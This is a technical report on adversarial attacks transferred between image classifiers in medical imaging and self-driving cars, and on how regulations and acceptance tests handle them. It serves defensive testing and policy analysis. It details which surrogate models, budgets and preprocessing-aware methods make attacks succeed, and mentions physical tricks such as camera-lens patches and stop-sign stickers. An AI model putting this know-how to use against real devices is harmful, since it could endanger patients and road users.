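Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly start with a network *pretrained* to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet, rather than with random weights, and then train it further on scans. Two networks pretrained this way may keep some of the same ImageNet features, which could help attacks transfer between them.

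Bortsova and colleagues tested the transfer of adversarial attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing cancer that had spread from the breast. They used two convolutional designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and a perturbation budget of about 2.5/255, less than a sixth of the usual 16/255. They trained all the networks in this experiment on the same data.

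The figures below are AUCs rather than attack success rates, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the two designs. For a single disease, AUC is the chance that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the attack has almost completely reversed the model's ranking.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
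|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both with random start, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both with random start, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Pretrained target, surrogate with random start, different designs | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

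Shared pretraining made attacks on the retinal and chest models much more effective, even between models of different designs, but it made attacks on the lymph node models less effective. Pretraining also improved accuracy most on retinal images and not at all on lymph nodes, so Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks become more alike when they keep more of what they learned from ImageNet. This is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

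The choice of surrogate could change a tester's conclusion. The pretrained retinal model's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 when the attack used a surrogate trained from random weights, and to 0.24 when it used a pretrained surrogate. Both surrogates differed in design from the retinal model.

The damage came from the perturbation's structure as well as its strength. In a separate test on retinal models trained from random initialization, FGSM at the same budget lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. With the same pixel changes shuffled into random positions, AUC was 0.85.

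To measure the effect of training data, Bortsova and colleagues trained the surrogate and target on images from different patients. For randomly initialized networks of the same design, AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images, from 0.48 to 0.56 on chest X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph nodes. Halving the surrogate's training data raised the retinal figure to 0.75. The researchers conclude that systems trained on private data are less exposed.

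But private data may not protect a pretrained model. In another test, the researchers trained retinal models on about 3,900 images and attacked them with adversarial images made on surrogate models, which were trained on about 39,000 images from other patients. When the target and surrogate were both pretrained, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 if they shared a design and to 0.45 if they didn't. The AUC of the chest and lymph node models fell by at most 0.11. All the images for each task came from one public dataset, so a hospital's private scans would probably differ more from the attacker's images than the two sets did in this test.

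### Products that share a foundation model

Many developers now build on a *foundation model*, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, and add a small classifier for their own task. If the foundation model is public, an attacker can download the largest part of the product, even if the supplier keeps the rest secret. The attacker would then have a level of access between white-box and black-box.

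Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven public foundation models for analysing tissue under a microscope. They built one fixed noise pattern on a model called UNI2-h, with a budget of 20/255, and added it to every image. A simple classifier for each foundation model then sorted the images into nine tissue types, a task where guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

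The adversarial pattern lowered accuracy on UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%. The same pattern, unchanged, also lowered accuracy on the other six models, including from 97.2% to 25.5% on Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% on Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. On tissue images from a different collection, the pattern lowered accuracy by about 20%.

These results are worrying because the attacker doesn't need to see a patient's image before designing the pattern, or to know which of the seven foundation models the target uses. However, all seven are vision transformers, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks. The classifiers also labelled only small patches of tissue. Yuntian Wang and colleagues expect whole-slide diagnoses to be affected too, but they didn't test any.

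*BAPLe++* (2026) reports that tampered prompts can carry hidden malicious behaviour from one medical foundation model to another, often with little loss of strength. *When Background Matters* (2026) applies transferred attacks to models that take both medical images and text. Neither paper tests a medical device.

### Misleadingly high success rates

Some high transfer rates reported for medical images are probably not evidence of transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven networks on retinal, skin, tissue and chest images, in which 91% to 93% of attacks transferred between transformers. But the tests used networks pretrained on ImageNet without further training on the medical tasks.

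Such a network would get most of the images wrong even without an attack. A random guess among the seven skin conditions in their dataset is wrong about 86% of the time. As in the 2026 benchmark, the success rates include these ordinary errors, which would explain why the rates barely changed with the perturbation budget. For attacks between convolutional networks, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues instead conclude that success has little to do with the size of a perturbation.

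### What research models reveal about marketed devices

Yuntian Wang and colleagues attacked only public research models, so they go too far when they write that their results show even proprietary systems, possibly including ones regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can be compromised. A commercial product may use private data, an unusual design or extra processing that weakens an attack. But a product built on one of the seven foundation models could be nearly as vulnerable as the research versions. Buyers usually can't tell which is the case unless the supplier discloses how it built the model.

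Bortsova and colleagues recommend that suppliers reveal less about a product's design and training data, while still publishing how they evaluated it. They also suggest avoiding standard components and pretraining where this doesn't significantly reduce performance. In their retinal experiment, training from random weights instead of pretraining lowered AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 on unaltered images. That would be a serious drawback, because every patient would face a higher risk of error even if nobody attacked the system.

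Secrecy about components also makes testing harder, because the retinal results show that a tester needs to know about a model's pretraining to choose a suitable surrogate. A supplier that doesn't publish this information should still disclose it confidentially to whoever tests the product.

### When a clinician reads the same image

A perturbation that fools a model may not change a doctor's reading of the image. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to produce realistic altered X-rays. For models that classify several diseases, the attack lowered AUC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of those images, and for 95.9% of images in a simpler, single-condition test.

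These were white-box attacks, and Pal and colleagues left transfer to future work. They also describe the clinician's assessment as a first step that more radiologists should repeat. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the clinician's reading changed too. The attack may have altered medical content in some of them, which would mean they weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. But doctors don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice, so repeat readings of the originals would help to separate the two explanations.

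Even if the doctor's reading is unaffected, that reading protects the patient only if the doctor examines the whole image and is willing to overrule the model. It does not protect against fraud if the doctor altered the image. An outside reviewer might also miss the fraud, because a dishonest doctor can choose borderline cases on which, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, even specialists disagree.

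An attacker can also change what the image shows. The Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC (2021) announced a simulated attack in which researchers altered mammograms to add or remove signs of cancer. According to Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists*, the AI model misread 69.1% of the altered images. Five breast radiologists tried to tell real images from fakes and were right between 29% and 71% of the time. *Jekyll* (2021) also proposes visible changes meant to mislead both doctor and model. A clinician's review offers much less protection against such forgeries than against small perturbations.

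### Triage and autonomous screening

A *triage* tool moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, so it can cause harm even if a doctor reads every image correctly. Suppose a hospital reads flagged X-rays within 15 minutes and all others within six hours. If an attack removes the flag from an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the doctor may still diagnose it correctly, but up to six hours after the scan. An attacker could also add false flags to healthy patients' scans, which would delay real emergencies.

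Such an attack might be hard to notice. Imaging Technology News reports that AI tools in the same department can define "urgent" differently, so staff may already be used to seeing them disagree. A test would also have to measure how long urgent scans wait, because counting only wrong final diagnoses would miss the harm.

In April 2018, the FDA announced its approval of the first image-analysis system that can diagnose a disease, in this case diabetic eye disease, without a clinician's input. In experiments by Finlayson and colleagues and by Bortsova and colleagues with pretrained surrogate and target models, transferred attacks damaged retinal models the most. Neither group tested the approved system, which may be built quite differently from the models they attacked. Even so, the lack of clinician input and the experimental results make retinal screening a sensible priority for the first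 independent tests of marketed products.

### Filters, detectors and integrity checks

Simple image processing offers little protection against the attack by Pal and colleagues. For one network, the attack lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.44. Blurring the images raised it only to 0.46, and JPEG compression had about the same effect. Adversarial training helped more, but raised AUC only to 0.54.

Software might detect altered images instead. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks that focus on diseased areas, cites earlier work that found adversarial medical images easy to detect, partly because the perturbations extended far beyond those areas. But an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to avoid it, so high detection rates against standard attacks are weak evidence of protection. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) reports that none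 of the earlier work on defences had considered such an attacker.

A more direct safeguard is to check that nobody has altered the file. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners immediately store a *hash* of each image, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches. This works regardless of how the attacker designed the perturbation or which surrogate they used.

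The check is useful only if the hospital keeps the codes where the attacker can't replace them, and compares them just before the model reads the image. Ordinary resizing or compression also changes the code, so the hospital has to calculate a new one after each legitimate change. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues found no universally shared way to verify the integrity of medical data. A buyer should ask which parts of the image's route a product's checks cover.

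A hash also can't reveal a change made before the scanner or camera recorded the image. Finlayson and colleagues tested visible patches that work on any image, and transferred patches reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks. They added the patches digitally, but suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could fix one to the camera lens. The patch would then be in the original photograph, so the hash would still match.

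## What do current rules and standards ask of a tester?

None of the main laws, guidance documents and standards for vehicles, medical devices and AI appears to require a test with attacks transferred from other models. The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among them that names adversarial examples, and its requirement doesn't apply yet. When it does, it will cover many medical devices but won't apply directly to cars. The other binding rules require manufacturers to control security or safety risks, and mostly let manufacturers and approval authorities choose the tests and pass marks.

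### Vehicle cybersecurity

UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. In the EU, all new cars have had to comply since July 2024. The United States hasn't joined the treaty behind it.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer didn't test enough.

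The regulation contains no perturbation budget, maximum attack success rate or list of attacks to try. But before an authority grants its first approval, it must tell the other authorities which minimum performance levels it applies. An authority could therefore set its own pass mark for adversarial tests without waiting for an amendment.

It is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a cybersecurity threat, because the regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples. The closest entry in its list of threats is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor. A sticker also changes what a sensor collects, but it doesn't touch the vehicle, and the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a road sign is not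 such a component. The authority could reply that the risk assessment must also cover any relevant risk that isn't on the list.

UNECE suggests comparing information from different sources to guard against falsified data. That could help against a sticker that fools only the camera, but researchers have also built objects that fool a camera and a lidar at the same time.

The regulation gives authorities more access than most testers have. Manufacturers must confidentially disclose enough about their systems for the authority to make its checks, and the authority must refuse approval if they don't. The authority could ask which public model a perception network was pretrained on, which would help it choose a realistic surrogate.

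### Automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries with type-approval, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do.

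The new rules for automated driving systems give testers few fixed tests to run. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an online database of vehicle regulations, the drafts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), and less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

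A tester might still be able to use the general safety benchmark, which UN News describes as a competent human driver. By definition, a person would read an adversarial example correctly, so a vehicle that drove through a junction because of a small sticker on the stop sign would seem to fall short of that benchmark. But this argument relies on the general standard, and a manufacturer might reply that deliberate attacks belong under Regulation No. 155.

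Incident reports might also miss such attacks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't tamper with a control unit, so a manufacturer might record the result as an ordinary perception error.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026, sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free from unreasonable safety risk. As with the UN rules, what this covers depends largely on which risks the manufacturer and the authority consider.

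In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The comment period runs until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed chapter on testing methods, but none of the proposed chapters it lists has cybersecurity or adversarial attacks in its title.

### A separate UN document on AI in vehicles

A UN working group is also writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. A draft circulated before its June 2026 meeting listed "adversarial input manipulation" as a risk, and France argued for keeping it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The industry group AAPC wanted the document to inform later rules without pre-empting them. Work is due to continue until June 2027, so the list could still change, but the document won't require anyone to test for the risk even if it stays in.

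Germany and Japan proposed that AI requirements include test criteria and thresholds. In October, the Netherlands instead proposed regulating how manufacturers manage AI, partly to avoid writing AI tests for each type of product. The German and Japanese proposal could lead to a common adversarial test, while the Dutch approach would probably leave each manufacturer to decide whether to include one in its own procedures.

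### Safety standards for road vehicles

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but authorities and courts may treat them as evidence of good practice.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken, such as a camera that misjudges distance because of a regularly spaced fence. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that cause this behavior, test the system under them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

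This division is awkward for adversarial attacks. If a fence happens to confuse a stereo camera, ISO 21448 covers the problem. If someone projects a similar pattern onto a vehicle to cause the same error, it becomes a security matter, although the weakness and perhaps the remedy are the same. A safety team might leave the problem to the security team, which might regard it as a perception error. A buyer should ask the supplier which team is responsible.

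ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more directly. According to *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, the specification describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. A tester could cite robustness to small perturbations as evidence, but would still have to justify the attacks and the threshold.

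UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case, which must be independently assessed. It sets no pass mark for safety performance. An assessor could challenge a safety case that omitted adversarial signs, but UL 4600 doesn't provide a standard test to settle the dispute.

### Medical devices

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of software-based medical devices that can connect to the internet to show that the devices are reasonably secure. The FDA explains what evidence it expects in its cybersecurity guidance, published in 2023 and revised in 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to be ready to justify another approach.

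The recommended tests include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, which feeds it malformed or unexpected inputs. The guidance covers device software in general and doesn't single out adversarial examples, and its tests can miss them. A penetration tester may show that an intruder can replace a scan but not check whether a slightly altered scan would fool the model. The inputs used in fuzz testing may resemble random noise, which rarely fools a classifier.

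The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists threats that include *model evasion*, where someone alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer. The FDA recommends security tests suited to the model's risks, such as fuzz and penetration testing, but doesn't specify an attack or a threshold. FDA guidance is non-binding, even when final.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is binding but more general. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, account for information security, and verify and validate the software. The regulation doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing, but researchers have published attacks on medical classifiers since at least 2018, so a notified body could reasonably argue that the state of the art now includes it. Non-binding EU guidance on device cybersecurity, last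 revised in 2020, suggests much the same tests as the FDA's.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, termed "adversarial examples" or "model evasion" in the article.

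The article doesn't prescribe a test. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must test the system before putting it on the market, using measures and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A hospital should therefore eventually receive figures, but they will be hard to compare if each provider tests with different attacks.

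*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The later date applies to medical AI if it is itself a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it.

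Three details could weaken the effect on medical devices. If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only saves staff time may fall outside it unless a fault could endanger someone. The Commission can also limit Article 15 for products whose own laws already give equivalent protection, and must specify any such cases by 2 August 2027. The Medical Device Regulation has no express equivalent to Article 15's wording on adversarial examples, which is a good argument against removing that requirement for medical devices.

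Vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules on AI in vehicles. Vehicle approval could therefore cover adversarial examples later, but car testers won't have a requirement to enforce under the AI Act in August 2028.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into something a provider can follow. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A provider therefore cannot yet use a harmonised standard to show that it meets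 Article 15's requirement on adversarial examples.

The Act may also help with access to the model. In the version adopted in 2024, a notified body can require further tests or carry out its own. If other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. It could then run white-box attacks, which a hospital usually can't do.

### Technical references

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (current edition March 2025) is a voluntary guide to terms, attacks and defences, and it explicitly covers transferred attacks. People writing a contract or test plan can use its definitions to specify what kind of attacker the tester should imitate. The taxonomy doesn't provide a test procedure, a required surrogate model or an acceptable success rate.

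The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover measuring the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use *formal methods*, which are ways to prove mathematically how a network will behave. For example, a tester might try to prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can alter the network's output for a particular scan. The person using the standard chooses the size of the change.

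Such a proof also rules out every transferred attack within the same budget on that image, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A successful formal test can therefore be stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. But the tester needs the network's weights, and proofs for large networks can require too much computation. Each proof also covers only the images and changes the tester analysed. It wouldn't cover a sticker, for example, unless the tester had described the possible stickers mathematically.

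### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Date and legal force | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Current text from January 2025; binding where countries apply it | Assess threats, including manipulated sensor data, and test protections sufficiently; no pass mark |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved June 2026; not yet in force | Manage safety, make a safety case and monitor vehicles; few strict tests |
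| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 2022, amended to March 2026; binding | Document that automated driving poses no unreasonable safety risk |
| ISO 21448 | 2022; voluntary | Look for conditions that make a working system unsafe; excludes cyberattacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024; voluntary | Use properties of the AI system to support a safety claim |
| UL 4600 | First edition 2020, third edition 2023; voluntary | Make a safety case and have it independently assessed; no pass mark |
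| FDA cybersecurity guidance | 2023, revised 2025; non-binding, but supports a legal duty | Identify threats and run security tests, including fuzz and penetration tests |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft from January 2025; non-binding | Consider model evasion and choose tests that suit the model's risks |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applied since May 2021; binding | Follow the state of the art, including information security, and validate the software |
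| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted 2024; binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Protect against adversarial examples where appropriate; provider sets the thresholds |
| NIST taxonomy | 2025; voluntary | Defines kinds of attack, including transferred attacks; no test procedure |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts from 2021 and 2023; voluntary | Measure robustness or try to prove it; user chooses the size of the change |

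### Attacks built on other models

The NIST taxonomy describes transferred attacks but doesn't require anyone to test for them. The binding rules are broad enough to allow such a test. Article 15 applies to an adversarial example whichever model the attacker built it on, and a vehicle authority could decide that testing under Regulation No. 155 is insufficient if it doesn't include transferred attacks. But a manufacturer could also comply in good faith without testing for them.

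IEEE 3129, published in 2023, is a more specific standard that provides indicators for testing image recognition services against common image defects and adversarial attacks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has collected IEEE standards on robustness testing among its references. But IEEE 3129 is voluntary, and none of the vehicle or medical rules in the table requires manufacturers to use it.

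White-box attacks are usually stronger than transferred ones, so a manufacturer that has run them thoroughly has a reasonable case for skipping a transfer test. But some defences make a model's gradients misleading, and a white-box attack can then fail on images where a transferred attack would succeed. An authority or buyer without the weights also can't repeat the manufacturer's white-box test.

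A rule that required only "adversarial testing" wouldn't be enough, because the result can depend on the choice of surrogate. The pretrained retinal model that Bortsova and colleagues attacked held up fairly well against attacks made with one surrogate and failed badly against attacks made with another. A supplier could report only the better result and truthfully say it had done the test.

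## How should an acceptance test measure transfer risk?

A tester should decide in advance which attacker to imitate, attack the product with images built on several different surrogate models, and count every image that fools it at least once. Testing clean images and images with random noise as well shows how much of the damage comes from the attack itself. A white-box test is a useful check because its images are built using the product's own model, so it should find more failures than a transferred attack. A perfect result applies only to the attacks and kinds of image tested.

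The tester should write down each choice before running the test. Otherwise they could pick the surrogates or budgets that make a product look good or bad.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Suya and colleagues also ask whether the attacker can query the target beforehand, how detailed the target's answers are, and how much relevant data the attacker has. The table applies these questions to two imaginary products.

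| Question | Traffic-sign camera | Retinal screening software |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | The car to miss a stop sign | A diagnosis of disease in a healthy eye |
| What can they change? | The surface of the sign | Every pixel of the image file |
| What feedback do they get? | The sign on the dashboard | A result for each image they submit |
| What data do they have? | Photographs of road signs | Public retinal images and their own patients' |

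An attacker may be able to make more queries than a tester expects. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that operators can mostly counter query-based attacks by limiting queries. That may work for an online service, but someone who owns a car can test as many stickers on it as they like by driving past them. Suya and colleagues describe a similar case in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights but allows unlimited queries.

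The tester also has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can query it, with no artificial limit on computing power. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and queries can't extract it. The weights of a network installed in thousands of cars probably don't meet that standard, because replacing them after a leak would mean retraining the network and updating every car.

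A sensible test would report results separately for two attackers, one who knows only what is public and one who also knows how the supplier designed and trained the model.

### Choosing surrogates

Carlini and colleagues advise starting with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, ideally trained on the same data. They also suggest using a strong adversarially trained model and attacking several surrogates at once. For the retinal product, this advice could lead to the following set.

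| Surrogate | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| Same design and pretraining as the product | One who knows or guesses how the supplier built it |
| Different design, same pretraining | One who knows only the starting network |
| Trained from random weights on public retinal images | One who builds a model independently |
| Adversarially trained network | One who suspects that the product is defended |
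| Small, simple network | One with little computing power |
| Several of these together | One who wants to avoid relying on a single guess |

The small network is included because it may be the best surrogate. In tests by Klause and Bunzel, AlexNet, an old and simple network, was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks, while the much larger RegNet_X_32GF was the worst for 8.

Fenaux and colleagues provide further evidence for using both defended and undefended surrogates. They ran nine attacks on 181 models and found that attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. On ImageNet, undefended targets lost 25 percentage points more accuracy to attacks built on undefended surrogates than to those built on the best defended one. Defended targets lost at least 1.7 points more to attacks built on defended surrogates. That difference is small, but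 defended targets lose little accuracy to begin with. Using only undefended surrogates understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

Matching the surrogate to the target isn't a reliable rule at every budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked three undefended networks with plain PGD at 16/255. The attack succeeded on 6.2% of images when the surrogate was an undefended ResNet-50 and on about 78% when it was an adversarially trained Swin-B. Fenaux and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, which may explain why their results differ.

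The tester should keep some of the surrogates secret from the supplier until the test is over. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a developer can make a model more robust by training it on attacks transferred from a fixed set of other networks. The method is legitimate and can help against unfamiliar surrogates too. But a supplier who trained on the tester's own surrogates would probably get a test result that overstated the model's robustness.

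### The 2025 proposal for measuring transfer risk

In their November 2025 paper, Cox and Bunzel propose choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target as measured by CKA, which compares the networks' internal activity. They reason that each model has its own regions of adversarial examples, and that two models are open to the same attack where these regions overlap. Nobody can map the regions, so the tester picks some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't, hoping to cover more of the regions.

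They recommend using more than two surrogates and suggest that five or more may be better. At least one should have a similarity score of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one a score of about 0.35 or lower. A regression model trained on earlier results to predict success rates would then estimate the risk.

Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible to test every surrogate and attack, and doubt that testing can achieve "full or even adequate coverage". They also can't say how the number of surrogates should depend on the complexity of the target. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that a mixed set of surrogates finds more failures than one chosen at random.

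The suggested similarity thresholds of 0.55 and 0.35 would be hard to use because few pairs of networks are likely to meet them. They come from Klause and Bunzel's study of 20 convolutional networks, where the average similarity was 0.45 and the standard deviation was 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one pair in 44 scores 0.55 or higher, and the same share scores 0.35 or lower. A tester choosing among the 19 other networks would on average find fewer than one surrogate in each group. Ranking the candidates by similarity and taking a few from each end would be more practical.

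There is also little evidence that testers can use similarity to identify the surrogates whose attacks transfer most often. SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5 were the most similar pair in that study, yet the transfer rate between them was among the lowest for black-box attacks. The regression also predicted poorly once the researchers pooled all the attacks.

Mixing similar and dissimilar surrogates is still sound because it guards against a wrong guess about the target. Until someone tests the similarity scores properly, a tester can choose the mix based on model design, pretraining, training data and defence. The tester should measure the attack success rate rather than predict it.

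### Choosing attacks and budgets

Carlini and colleagues point out that running nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and I-FGSM, adds little. A better test uses a strong attack from each of several classes, such as attacks that average gradients, use transformed copies of the image or modify the surrogate. If the threat model allows queries, the test should also include an attack that uses the target's scores and one that uses only its final answer.

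The choice of budget can change the result as much as the choice of attack. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, that Hanrui Wang and colleagues measured on the three undefended networks, using an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attacker's aim and budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Any wrong answer, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| A chosen wrong answer, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
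| A chosen wrong answer, 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Hanrui Wang and colleagues argue that results at 16/255 overstate true transfer, because such a large change can spoil the image for any model. That can't be the whole explanation, since PGD was allowed equally large changes and rarely succeeded. The distinction between true transfer and a spoiled image also matters less to a buyer. If a person can still read the image easily and an attacker could realistically make the change, a wrong output is a product failure whatever the reason.

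A test should use several perturbation budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and plot the attack's success rate against the budget. The curve also helps testers check the attack, because success should rise with the budget and a very large budget should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each by up to 0.5 can turn any image plain grey.

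The attacked image also has to reach the model the way a real image would. For medical software, the tester should save it in the hospital's file format and send it through the same compression and resizing as a patient's scan. For a car's camera, the tester should print the pattern and film it at several distances and in different light. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails a per-pixel test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. This is plausible when the attacker can edit the file, but less so for a car's camera, because printing may destroy a faint pattern.

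The tester should also design the attack with this processing in mind. Djilani and colleagues cite research in which ignoring a system's preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective, while attacks that allowed for it easily overcame it. Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested eight methods of cleaning an image before classification, including blurring and heavy JPEG compression. They built the attack using a ninth method, and at 4/255 it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against the other eight. A supplier therefore can't rely on keeping its filter secret, although the 80.4% is not an estimate for an unknown product, because the attacker had the classifier itself.

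### Clean and random-noise controls

Each attacked image needs a clean copy and a noisy copy that go through the same processing. In the noisy copy, every pixel moves by the full perturbation budget, up or down at random.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Noise of the same size as the attack makes it misclassify 18 of those 900, and the attack makes it misclassify 135. If the 100 images it already got wrong stay wrong, a tester who counts every error will report a success rate of 23.5%. Among the 900 images the model originally got right, the attack succeeded on 15% and noise on 2%, so about 13 percentage points come from the design of the perturbation rather than its size.

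The tester should try as many random noise patterns as attacks on each image. If they try 12 attacks and count any success, they should do the same with 12 random patterns. Comparing the best of 12 attacks with a single noisy copy would exaggerate the difference between attacks and noise.

Hanrui Wang and colleagues used only images that all the models in a comparison classified correctly. This treats the models equally, but it leaves out images that any of them misclassified, which may be the easiest to attack. A test of a single product can use any clean image that the product classifies correctly.

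Random noise can't replace adversarial attacks in an acceptance test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Comparing with a white-box test

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can and also use the target's gradients, so a white-box test should find more failures, often many more. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. AutoAttack, with full access to the model, succeeded on 43.84% of images, while the attacks that relied only on transfer from undefended surrogates succeeded on 1.0% to 2.9%.

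If the transferred attack fools the model more often than the white-box attack does, the white-box test is flawed. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear example in two networks trained on one-step attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent on 10,000 images under a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256.

| Target | Attack built on the target | Best attack built on another network |
|---|---|---|
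| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 36.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary training | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 31.0 |

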